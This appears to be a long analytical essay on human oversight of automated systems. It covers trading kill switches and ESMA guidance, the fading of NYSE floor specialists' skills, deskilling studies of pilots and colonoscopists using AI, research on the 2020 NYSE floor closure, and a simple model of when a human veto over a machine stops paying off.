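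The trader's cancellation is still the clearest case here of a human veto that worked. Without it, the algorithm would have gone on selling from the remaining $24.6 billion for the rest of the day. The veto was possible partly because the algorithm was designed to trade gradually, so 14 minutes was soon enough to matter. At Knight's speed it might not have been. The trader also knew what the position should have been and so had only one number to check, while a monitor who saw 284 large orders had to work out whether somebody had meant to send them.

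An earlier error at Citigroup happened because staff stepped in without that knowledge. In May 2018 a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which meant buying and selling the same number at the same closing price. The exchange's software rejected both orders for being too large. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first part. They found the rejected sale after the auction had closed. Citigroup had bought 2 million shares with no matching sale, pushed up the price and lost $2.7 million.

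After the crash of May 2022, European regulators jointly examined firms' limits, which partly led to ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026. ESMA writes that a block which a trader or trading desk can override is not a hard block. It recommends that dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order. It also wants firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, which is the check that Power Peg had lost. ESMA considers a firm to be trading by algorithm even if a trader authorises each order, as long as a computer has chosen the price, timing or quantity.

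### The habit of not interfering

A kill switch also depends on someone being willing to use it, and trading firms have reasons to discourage that. *High-Frequency Trader Subjectivity* (Borch and Lange, 2017), a sociological study based on interviews with people who work with high-speed trading algorithms, describes firms that train staff not to interfere with a running algorithm. The main reason traders give is that someone watching losses mount is tempted to step in at the wrong moment, and automation was supposed to take emotions like fear and greed out of the decision. Traders can also become attached to their algorithms, which presumably makes some too eager to meddle and others too slow to switch them off.

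The reasoning is sound within limits. Suppose an algorithm makes an average of $10,000 a day, and its daily results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $50,000. It will lose more than $40,000 on about one day in six, or 40 days in a trading year, even when it is working properly. A trader who switches it off for the day after each of these losses gives up about $400,000 of an expected $2.5 million, and is no longer running the strategy that the firm tested. A sudden shutdown may also leave the firm holding half of a trade that was meant to balance. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, which implies that a careless shutdown could disrupt it.

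In principle, the habit of not second-guessing a strategy should not affect use of the kill switch, which is for malfunctions. But in the first minutes a malfunction can look like an ordinary bad day, especially to someone who sees only a growing loss. A person with this training will tend to look for an explanation before acting. That is sensible when a mistaken shutdown costs $10,000, but the delay is ruinous when the firm is losing $10 million a minute, as Knight did on average.

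Neither the SEC nor the British regulators blamed this norm for the delays at Knight and Citigroup, where staff seem to have been more confused than reluctant. Interviews can also show what firms teach without showing how often people obey it. The norm's effect on real accidents is therefore uncertain, but its effect on the veto is easier to see. Staff keep the formal right to stop the algorithm but learn to regard using it as a failure of discipline. This weakens their freedom to say no, even though no rule forbids it. It also leaves few interventions on record, so a firm may not find out whether its staff can use the switch well.

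A firm can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance when to stop the algorithm. In the example, a sound strategy would lose more than $150,000 in one day by chance less than once in five years, so a rule to stop at that loss would rarely interrupt it. Software can apply such a rule faster than a person can, so the person who sets the limit has much more real authority over the algorithm than the person watching the screen.

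That figure is harder to set when nobody can say how the algorithm normally behaves. ESMA reports that some firms now use AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals that a conventional algorithm acts on, often with no human intervention. A strange order may be a fault, or it may reflect a pattern that no person has noticed. ESMA expects firms to allow for this when they set their automatic limits. It also says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. RTS 6 doesn't specifically address AI, but it requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA infers from this that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

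Some firms fall short of that even with ordinary algorithms. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms and found adequate pre-trade limits at all of them. But at some, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the trading effectively.

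## What happened to the supervisors' skills

Some of the compliance staff in the FCA's review may never have understood the algorithms they were supposed to challenge. The NYSE's specialists, by contrast, knew how to run a market by hand in 2003, but within five years the exchange had taken most of that work away.

A workforce can lose a skill in three ways. People who keep their jobs may get worse at a task for lack of practice, experienced people may leave, or firms may stop training newcomers, so that the skill disappears when the last people who have it retire. The third loss is much harder to reverse than the first two. Practice can restore a faded skill, and an employer can hire back people who left, as the NYSE did when it put former floor traders on the team that redesigned its market in 2008.

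The exchange record documents the departures well. It offers only indirect evidence about training and almost none about fading.

### Who left the floor

People at specialist firms expected to lose their jobs because of the Hybrid Market. According to WatersTechnology's *'Hybrid Market' Spurs Specialists' Layoffs*, they joked that its name stood for "Have Your Bags Ready In December". In January 2007, *Trading the floor for the computer* (Vanek Smith, 2007) reported that the exchange had laid off nearly a fifth of its employees. Credit Suisse and Wachovia were cutting back on the floor, and many independent firms had left it. A broker with more than thirty years there said "you could play shuffle board in here", despite expecting 1.4 billion shares to trade that day.

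Specialist firms laid off so many clerks and specialists that three of the exchange's five trading rooms closed, Beunza and Millo report. One firm returned its licence without trying to sell it because it thought the licence was worthless.

These accounts don't record which people left. A firm that cuts its staff probably tries to keep its best traders, so the average skill of those who stayed may have risen. One specialist whom Beunza and Millo watched in 2003 was still on the floor in 2008, working for a different firm. The loss of the clerks may have done more lasting harm, because specialists had learned the job by working as clerks first.

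Futures exchanges have better records of individual careers. NYMEX, the New York energy exchange, introduced round-the-clock electronic trading in 2006, and Osipovich, a journalist writing for Risk.net, describes how business then moved out of its trading pits. In *Trader Survival*, Boyd and Kurov (2012) used transaction records from this period to study how traders adapted and why some survived. Such records can show who stayed in business, but survival is a poor measure of the old skill. A floor trader might last by learning to use a screen or by having more capital, while a more skilled pit trader went under. Floor traders also traded for a living rather than supervising a market.

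The closure of most of CME's futures pits in 2015 raises a similar difficulty. Gousgounis and Onur (2016) suggest that floor trading may have moved to the electronic market fairly smoothly, despite former floor traders' concerns. But a market can move smoothly even if its traders' skills don't carry over. That November, in a tribute rather than a study, FIA (2015), the futures industry's association, wrote that the floors had "nurtured many generations of extraordinary traders", who worked very differently from electronic ones. If it is right, closing the floors also removed a place where traders learned skills that electronic trading doesn't teach.

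### From gut feeling to rule

The market maker with six screens, whom Beunza and Millo watched in 2009, had turned his gut feeling into an algorithm. They write that the algorithm replicated his old approach, but this seems doubtful, because he used to wait for a buy order to appear among the sell orders, while the algorithm's three-dollar rule depended only on the price.

The two methods would often disagree. Suppose a stock that averages $40 falls to $36.90 on an unbroken run of sell orders. The rule would trigger a purchase, but a specialist in 2003 would have waited because no buyer had appeared yet. If buyers had begun to appear at $38, the specialist would have bought then, even though the price was still too high to trigger the rule.

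The real algorithm may have been more elaborate than this description. But in 2009 its owner could still tell whether it was behaving sensibly, because he remembered the judgment it replaced. Someone who learned the job from the six screens would know the three dollars but not what they were meant to capture. So the market maker may have kept his skill, but others could no longer learn it by doing his job.

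### Whether the auctions kept the skill alive

Beunza and Millo thought the opening and closing auctions kept people on the floor from losing their skills. Specialists ran the auctions by hand every day, much as an army trains in peacetime, and so stayed ready for a crisis. The auctions also brought in up to 70 percent of specialists' income, which gave their firms a good reason to run them well.

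This was plausible in 2009, but it depends on people running the auctions. With about 3,400 securities on the exchange, the NYSE's percentages imply roughly 1,900 manual openings and closings a day in February 2020 and about 450 a day from July to October 2020. The number may have changed since.

Running a close by hand also gives DMMs narrower practice than it once did, because brokers no longer call out orders for it. A DMM still practices judging an imbalance but gets little practice in calming a crowd of sellers or persuading a buyer to come forward.

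Beunza and Millo were unsure that the arrangement would last. One of their three warnings was that short daily sessions might preserve the auction routine among people who already knew it without being enough to train their successors. Neither the exchange nor the DMM firms seem to have published how many DMMs have joined since 2008 or how they learned the job. But a specialist who was 35 in 2003 is 58 in 2026, so many of the people who ran continuous trading by hand must have retired or be close to it. Their successors have had even less practice than Beunza and Millo assumed.

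They also warned that firms would shift their spending on talent and innovation to electronic trading as it brought in more of their income. No public budgets show whether this happened, but the signs support it. One market maker they interviewed worked for Getco, which they list as a high-frequency trading firm, so its original business was electronic trading. And by late 2020, DMM firms had invested in algorithms that ran most auctions, the work that was supposed to preserve manual skill.

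Beunza and Millo's remaining warning was that circuit breakers for individual stocks would end the switch to manual trading. This had largely happened before their paper came out in 2015, because Limit Up-Limit Down had begun to replace the liquidity replenishment points two years earlier. But the DMMs probably lost little practice as a result. By Beunza and Millo's figures, the exchange had about 50 of these switches on a normal day, or one for every 65 or so of its listed securities. DMMs can also still run the auction that reopens a stock after a pause. They lost far more practice to the spread of electronic auctions, which was not among the three warnings.

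No study has measured DMMs' skill over time. The NYSE's comparison of reopening prices in 2021 tested only whether DMMs did better on the floor than at home. The slow openings of 24 August 2015 aren't clear evidence of lost skill, because the DMMs had to open so many stocks by hand at once that specialists at their best might have been just as slow. Direct evidence of fading skill has to come from other occupations, where researchers tested people with the machine switched off.

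### Why watching a machine might wear away skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge set out the classic reasons to expect supervisors' skills to fade. The paper is mainly about industrial plants where operators watch an automatic process and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over is harder than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, yet these operators have had less recent practice than someone who runs the process by hand all day.

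Bainbridge argued that long periods of monitoring can turn an expert operator back into a beginner. An expert can settle a process at a new level with a few well-timed moves, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has lost this skill then has trouble telling whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own overcorrection.

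Supervisors lose knowledge as well as manual skill. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge therefore worried that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. By this reasoning, the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

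Bainbridge also observed that a person who takes over suddenly doesn't know what the process has been doing, however skilled they are, and this is easy to confuse with faded skill. Manual operators often came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. In 2003, a specialist working at mid-morning had handled a stock's orders since the opening. A DMM whose algorithm opened the stock may know much less about the day's trading when a pause at 10:15 calls for a manual auction. A bad price in that auction would not show that the DMM's skill had faded.

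The paper bases its argument on earlier research and doesn't measure how quickly skill declines. Operators don't always let their skills decline. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual control.

### Airline pilots

Experiments on pilots suggest that some skills fade much faster than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls held up well, but they had become worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations.

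Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this affects pilots' manual skills. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off. Only two also practised without the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to move the controls.

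Pilots handled the aircraft fairly well. While approaching the airport area with both aids off, they missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 7 of 48 tasks, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be chance. They did worse in the rush after an abandoned landing, missing their assigned speed in 12 of 32 tasks in one of the two manual conditions.

The researchers found more frequent and more significant problems in the thinking tasks, navigation and fault-finding, than in basic handling. For navigation, the pilots had to use radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill all 16 had once learned but none still practised. Nearly all of them could tune a beacon and reach it, but they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Errors that large suggest a forgotten step rather than a mistake in handling the controls. For fault-finding,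 the researchers secretly disabled the warning system and introduced instrument faults.

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds were off the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot and 7 percent of the time when they flew without either aid. Performance on the thinking tasks was associated with how much a pilot's mind wandered while the automation was on. The researchers concluded that keeping these skills may depend on staying actively engaged while supervising.

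The study's main weakness is that it tested its 16 volunteers only once, so it can show that they were poor at a task but not that they had got worse. The test was also harsher than a real flight because the copilot had been told not to point out problems. The 1971 experiment did test pilots before and after a break, and it found the same split between handling and thinking. Setting the price in a difficult auction is a thinking task. If the split holds on a trading floor, DMMs would keep their fluency at the terminal longer than their judgment of a price.

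### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It was on for some days and off for others, so doctors who had got used to it still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared those examinations with ones done before the AI was introduced.

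The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. Allowing for chance, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the fall.

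Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme between the two periods, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been seeing different patients or working faster. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which could happen if those high rates had been partly luck.

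A further reason for doubt is that the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients when the AI was on. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the AI would probably have made up for more of it. The lower rate suggests that something reduced detection whether or not the AI was on, though the gap between 25.3 and 28.4 percent could be chance.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) questioned the interpretation in a letter printed under the study's own title. They argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a machine reliably spots growths for them. They called this "skill reallocation" and considered it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the original researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses,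 not to provide definitive conclusions.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a larger test from Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The study counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

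| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. A temporary effect would fit a change in habits of attention better than a loss of knowledge. It seems unlikely that doctors with decades of experience forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like.

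The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the group had up to two years to improve for other reasons.

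The same problem affects Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at a single centre with AI installed in half the examination rooms. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at it beforehand kept improving. But over three years, ordinary learning could hide a modest loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal.

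These studies can't test Bainbridge's worry about later generations. Even the less experienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial and then completed a phase without AI. Nobody in that trial had learned the job with the machine already in use, unlike a DMM who joins the NYSE floor today.

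## Whether markets do better with the remaining humans

The closest thing to a test of the DMMs' skill came in March 2020, when the NYSE closed its trading floor and continued trading electronically. Economists could then check whether prices got worse without people on the floor. If they did, the people had been useful, but that wouldn't show that they had authority over the machine.

### Two measures and a method

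Hendershott and Moulton judged the Hybrid Market by the effective spread, a round-trip trading cost equal to twice the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the quote. If the best bid for a share is $39.98 and the best offer is $40.02, the midpoint is $40.00. If a buyer pays $40.01, the effective spread is two cents, or 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent).

A pricing error is the gap between the price of a trade and what the share was worth given the information available. Nobody can observe that value, so economists infer it from how the price moves afterward. If a large order pushes the price from $40.00 to $40.05 and the price soon settles at $40.01, they count the one-cent rise that lasted as information and the other four cents as error.

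Economists often use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of an event from other influences. The method compares the change in a group the event affected with the change in a similar group it did not affect. If spreads on NYSE stocks rose from 5 to 9 basis points while spreads on Nasdaq stocks rose from 6 to 9, the estimated effect of the event on NYSE spreads is one basis point, assuming they would have risen by the other three anyway.

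### The closure of 23 March 2020

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) applied this method to the closure in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, comparing NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which has no floor to close. Spreads widened and pricing errors grew on the NYSE stocks relative to the Nasdaq stocks. The errors grew by 2 to 6 percent, according to *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a press release from the University at Buffalo, Roesch's employer. Rearick, in *Human Stock Traders Still Have an Edge Over Robots at the NYSE*, reports that the proportional spread rose by 11 percent.

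These are small amounts on any one trade. In the example, an 11 percent rise would widen the effective spread from 2 cents to about 2.2 cents and raise the cost of buying $1 million of shares from $250 to about $278. The pricing error would grow from 4 cents to at most 4.24 cents. Roesch told Rearick that the cost falls mainly on those who trade often or in large amounts.

The closure came in March 2020, the most volatile month in 33 years, and the pandemic may have hurt the NYSE's industrial companies more than Nasdaq's technology companies. If so, difference-in-differences would attribute some of the pandemic's effect to the closure. Matching similar stocks reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

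The reopening provides a second test, because the exchange brought people back in stages. Floor brokers returned first, while DMMs kept working remotely (NYSE, 2020). About 80 brokers came back, a quarter of the usual number, according to *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. Some DMMs followed three weeks later (Markets Media, *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17*, 2020).

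| From | Floor brokers | DMMs |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | none | remote, with algorithms running the auctions |
| 26 May | about 80 | still remote |
| 17 June | reduced numbers | some back and able to run auctions by hand, but not to accept spoken orders |

If losing the brokers' orders had been the only problem, the market should have recovered from 26 May. Recovery should have come only from 17 June, when brokers and DMMs were both in the building again, if the problem was the lost contact between them. Brogaard and colleagues conclude from the two reopenings that people who meet in person exchange valuable information that algorithms lack. For instance, a broker might mention that a client would probably buy 200,000 shares if the price slipped a little. No order type can convey a probable purchase, but a DMM who hears about it can quote a better price. As a further reason, Roesch told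 the University at Buffalo that clients can leave a broker some latitude in how to handle an order.

The finding that trading got worse seems more secure than the explanation. Few people came back in June, and by then markets were calmer. In 2009, Beunza and Millo also saw a market maker's post go an hour without a visit from a broker, which is hard to reconcile with a large role for conversation. But they may have been there at the wrong time of day. Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* quotes an early draft by Brogaard and colleagues in which trading worsened most around the opening and closing auctions, when brokers and market makers have most to discuss.

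### Late orders at the close

The closure also took some privileges away from investors, according to a commentary by Bacidore, a former NYSE researcher, carried by John Lothian News. They lost information from the floor and the D Order, a late order for the close that only floor brokers can send. They also lost a better place in the queue, because a floor broker's order can share a trade with orders that arrived earlier at the same price.

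Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, argue that the D Order makes the closing auction worse. They studied S&P 500 stocks from 2011 to 2018. Ordinary investors had to commit their orders by 3:50, but the exchange left D Orders out of its published figures until 3:55. Suppose the figures at 3:50 show orders to buy 100,000 shares and to sell 60,000, while brokers hold D Orders to sell another 50,000. An outsider sees a shortage of 40,000 shares and offers to sell some. At 3:55 the shortage turns into a surplus of 10,000, and the outsider can't cancel. The published imbalance switched sides at 3:55 on about 15 percent of occasions.

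The early figures were therefore a poor guide to the closing price. Just before 3:55, the price at which the auction would have cleared was more than 105 basis points away from it, compared with about 10 on Nasdaq. On a $40 share, those gaps are more than 42 cents and about 4 cents.

The NYSE's closing price itself was much less bad. It moved from the last trading price by only 0.3 to 0.6 basis points more than Nasdaq's did, or at most a quarter of a cent on the same share. But more of the move proved to be a mistake, with an average of 66 percent reversing by the next morning's opening, compared with 27 percent on Nasdaq.

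When the floor closed, D Orders disappeared and the early figures improved at once. The share of the auction's final volume that the exchange had already matched at 3:55 rose from 56 percent to 84 percent. The error in the early price fell by more than 100 basis points relative to Nasdaq. Both changes reversed when the brokers came back on 26 May. The DMMs were still at home then, so the brokers' orders had almost certainly been making the early figures less accurate.

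Hu and Murphy are less convincing on the closing price. During the closure, the last-second jump grew by about 4 basis points relative to Nasdaq. They argue that this doesn't show a worse auction, because a jump is an error only if it reverses, and overnight reversals didn't increase. They infer a slight improvement because the reversals seemed to weaken a little, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The later version of *Vestigial Tails?*, published in *Management Science*, makes a stronger claim. It attributes the NYSE's stronger reversals to large last-minute imbalances and treats the closure as support for a causal link.

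### What the two exchanges made of it

Both exchanges published their own analyses within weeks, and both had money at stake. The NYSE sells access to its floor, and Hu and Murphy estimate that it earned between $52 million and $101 million in fees from D Orders alone in 2018. Nasdaq, which has no floor, competes with the NYSE for companies' listings.

In the week the brokers returned, NYSE reported that more of its closing auctions were pricing stocks near their average price in late trading, and that opening prices had moved closer to the trading that followed. It credited the floor for both improvements. But the DMMs were still remote and algorithms were still opening the stocks, so human judgment at the post can't explain the better openings. The brokers' orders or a calmer week might explain them.

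*Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* (Mackintosh 2020), by Nasdaq's chief economist, compares large companies listed on Nasdaq and the NYSE during March 2020. Those on Nasdaq had narrower spreads and steadier auction prices, and Mackintosh concluded that a human trader with a competitive advantage "seems to make things worse for everyone else". Most of his figures compare one exchange with the other, so they also reflect the kinds of company each one lists. The changes after the NYSE closed its floor on 23 March are more informative, and several count against him. Near the end of the trading day, Nasdaq's spreads were 13 percent lower than the NYSE's while the floor was open and 25 percent lower after it closed. The NYSE's quotes matched the best price in the market 36 percent of the time before the closure and 28 percent after it. The change at the opening supports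 him, since Nasdaq's advantage in spreads shrank from 48 percent to 38 percent. He had only about a week of data with the floor closed.

### How far the findings agree

The table shows what happened to NYSE stocks, relative to Nasdaq stocks, when the floor closed.

| What the researchers measured | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional spread | about 11 percent wider | Rearick, on Brogaard and colleagues |
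| Pricing errors | 2 to 6 percent larger | University at Buffalo, on the same study |
| Error in the auction price published at 3:55 | more than 100 basis points smaller | Hu and Murphy |
| Jump from the last trading price to the closing price | about 4 basis points larger | Hu and Murphy |
| Gap between the closing price and the previous five minutes' trading | more than 3 basis points larger | Mackintosh |
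| Gap between the opening price and the next five minutes' trading | slightly smaller | Mackintosh |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears because the findings measure different things. Trading through the day can become more expensive while the forecast of the closing price becomes more accurate. Losing the D Order could even cause both an accurate forecast and a bigger jump at the close. Without late orders, the figures at 3:55 are nearly complete, but no new sellers can step in when there are too many buyers.

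The real disagreement is about the closing price. Roesch says auction quality fell, while Hu and Murphy say it generally rose. Yet their facts are compatible, since Hu and Murphy also found a larger jump, as did Mackintosh, who had every reason to prefer the opposite. They differ on whether the jump was a mistake, and two months of overnight reversals in a pandemic are too noisy to settle that. Only about half of the increase had gone by early July, although D Orders had returned to 30 percent of closing volume within two days of the brokers' return. Some of the increase probably had nothing to do with the brokers and might reflect the DMMs who were still at home, or the state of the companies.

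In a footnote, Hu and Murphy suggest another way to reconcile the results. Some DMM firms have other business on the floor, so the brokers' privileges at the close may partly subsidise the narrow spreads that DMMs have to maintain during the day. Closing the floor would then improve the auction's figures but widen the spreads. This is a guess, and it holds only if DMM firms cut back their quoting within days of losing the subsidy.

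### A market maker with a duty to trade

The DMMs' algorithms and obligations stayed in place throughout the closure, as the NYSE's chief operating officer, Blaugrund, explained in Markets Media's *Trading Loses Color*. Almost the reverse had happened five years earlier, on 8 July 2015, when a technical fault stopped all trading on the NYSE from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. The DMMs were presumably at their posts, but neither they nor their algorithms could trade there. The same shares kept trading on other exchanges.

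The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) shows that between 11:24 and 11:43 the average gap between the best buying and selling prices of NYSE-listed stocks rose 47 percent, from 18.3 basis points to 26.9. For Nasdaq-listed stocks it rose 1.7 percent. The money on offer at the best prices fell by a fifth. Trading moved to the other exchanges, and for large companies the gap soon returned to about normal. The gap rose most for small companies, by 51 percent.

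An unrelated fault halted another American exchange in the same week. Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi (2017) compared the two halts in *Designated market makers still matter*. Losing the other exchange's voluntary market makers had no noticeable effect on the market as a whole, but losing the NYSE's DMMs made trading harder everywhere. They infer that DMMs improve the market considerably, even though their formal obligations are mild.

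The outage removed a whole exchange along with its DMMs, which weakens this clever comparison. According to the SEC, the NYSE alone had the best price for between 7 and 11 percent of the day, more than any rival, and some of those quotes came from traders other than DMMs. *Liquidity Provision Contracts* examines the DMMs' duty more directly. It compares nearly alike stocks just above and just below an average volume of one million shares a day, where the NYSE's demands on DMMs change. Trading was better where the demands were stricter, but the financial rewards change at the same line, so DMMs may have been responding to those instead.

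NYSE promotes its DMMs with a less impressive figure, saying they are within 10 basis points of the best price more than 66 percent of the time in S&P 500 stocks. In the SEC's data from before the outage, the whole gap between buying and selling prices for large NYSE companies was 4.5 basis points, so few customers would ever reach a quote 10 basis points away from the best price.

None of this requires a human, since a DMM's algorithm does the quoting whether or not anyone is in the building. But spreads widened in 2020 with the duty still in place, so the duty can't fully explain the floor's value.

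### The livestock pits

Chicago's futures pits had no equivalent of the DMM. Traders called locals bought and sold there for their own profit, and customers could choose between the pits and the electronic market. Gousgounis and Onur (2023), in *The End of an Era*, studied what customers lost when CME closed its cattle and hog pits on 6 July 2015. They compared customers who had done about a third of their trading in the pits with customers who had only traded electronically.

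Customers tended to choose the pit for large orders, for contracts with a distant expiry date, and when electronic orders were taking longer to fill. They wanted to trade at once and paid extra for it. They were less likely to use the pit when prices were volatile, which doesn't fit the usual claim that human traders are most valuable in a turbulent market. However, other research that Gousgounis and Onur cite found that floor trading rose when markets were under stress.

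After the pits closed, the cost of former pit users' electronic orders rose by about $2 a contract for live cattle and $3 for lean hogs, relative to other customers' costs. But their trading as a whole became cheaper by about half a basis point in both markets, a sizeable saving given that the average cost in the pits had been 1.64 basis points for live cattle and 1.85 for hogs.

Both results can be true, though they seem contradictory. Suppose a customer trades 60 contracts electronically at a cost of 1 basis point and 40 urgent ones in the pit at 2, for an average of 1.4. If the pit closes and the urgent contracts then cost 1.5 on the screen, the electronic average rises from 1 to 1.2 and the overall average falls from 1.4 to 1.2. Some of the actual saving may be less welcome, since customers may have given up on urgent trades they could no longer make quickly.

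The people in the pits provided something customers wanted, at a price most of the market would not pay. farmdoc daily (2015), a publication by agricultural economists, argued that even with no fees the pits could not have competed with the narrower spreads in electronic trading. A customer who can no longer choose the pits may still be worse off in a way that average costs don't measure, and Gousgounis and Onur leave it to regulators and traders to decide whether that choice was worth keeping.

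### Useful people and people with authority

These studies suggest three ways people on a trading floor might improve prices, none of which involves a veto. A broker can tell a DMM about a hesitant buyer, but the DMM or the DMM's algorithm decides what to do with that information. A market maker with a duty to trade has less freedom to refuse than anyone else in the market. And brokers can enter late orders because the exchange's rules reserve that privilege for them. As Bacidore pointed out during the closure, the NYSE could have let everyone send D Orders electronically. The auction would then have had the same late orders, with the same benefits and drawbacks, without needing brokers.

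The only real veto on the floor is the DMM's power to take an auction away from the algorithm and set a different price. The closure removed that power too. Blaugrund warned that no human DMM would step in manually if an algorithm could not open a stock. Some of the damage Brogaard and colleagues measured may therefore come from the loss of the veto, but their method can't isolate that part. A recovery after 17 June would be equally consistent with DMMs overruling the algorithm and with DMMs talking to brokers.

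Market averages are also a poor way to detect the effect of a veto. Suppose a DMM prevents a 10 percent pricing error in one opening out of a thousand. That matters a great deal to anyone trading that stock, but it lowers the average error by only one basis point, which would be easy to miss among the other changes of a month like March 2020. A rise of 11 percent in the spread on ordinary trades more likely comes from something people do all day than from an occasional veto. The direct test would be to record the price the algorithm was about to set each time a DMM ran an auction by hand, and then compare both prices with later trading. Neither the exchange nor the DMM firms have published such a comparison.

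Whether people on the floor improve the market is a separate question from whether they have authority over it. Fleet's specialists had real authority and used it at their customers' expense. A floor broker today may well improve prices without being able to stop a single trade. The broker's contribution counts in full if the exchange only wants to know whether the floor is worth its rent. But someone who relies on the floor as a safeguard needs a person there who can stop the machine when it goes wrong, and better average prices are no evidence that anyone can. The floor was open on the morning in January 2023 when the exchange's system skipped most of its opening auctions, and nobody there stopped the system from trading.

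## Why a veto loses value as the machine improves

A person who can stop a machine when it is wrong will sometimes also stop it when it is right. As the machine improves, the supervisor has fewer errors to catch but just as many chances to interfere by mistake. A veto can therefore come to do more harm than good, even if the supervisor's skill and attention never slip.

Suppose a machine errs in a fraction *e* of its decisions. The supervisor catches a share *s* of those errors and wrongly stops a share *f* of the good decisions. An error that gets through costs *L*, and a false stop costs *C*. Per decision, the veto is worth

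*e*·*s*·*L* − (1 − *e*)·*f*·*C*.

The first term is the loss the supervisor prevents, and the second is the harm the supervisor causes. For example, a supervisor might catch 60 percent of errors and wrongly stop 2 percent of good decisions, where each error causes a loss of 100 and each false stop a loss of 1.

| | Machine errs 5% of the time | Machine errs once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented, per decision | 3.00 | 0.006 |
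| Harm from false stops, per decision | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Value of the veto | 2.98 | −0.014 |
| Share of vetoes that are right | 61% | 0.3% |

The same supervisor is valuable in the first column and slightly harmful in the second, where 997 of every 1,000 vetoes are mistakes. The benefit of correct vetoes equals the harm of mistaken ones when the machine makes about one error in 3,000 decisions. If the supervisor loses skill and catches 20 percent of errors instead of 60, the veto stops helping sooner, at about one error in 1,000.

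The formula also assumes that checking a decision takes no effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes people who accept a machine's answer even though their own would be more accurate, because the small gain isn't worth the effort of working it out. If the effort of checking a decision counts as a loss of just 0.05 in the example, the veto stops being worthwhile once the machine's error rate falls to about one in 860.

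Errors can still matter after a veto has become worthless, because better machines tend to get more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while its error rate halves, so it approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

### Why attention falls as well

As the machine makes fewer errors, its supervisor probably catches a smaller share of them. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and economists have found reasons why even a perfectly rational supervisor would stop trying to catch errors.

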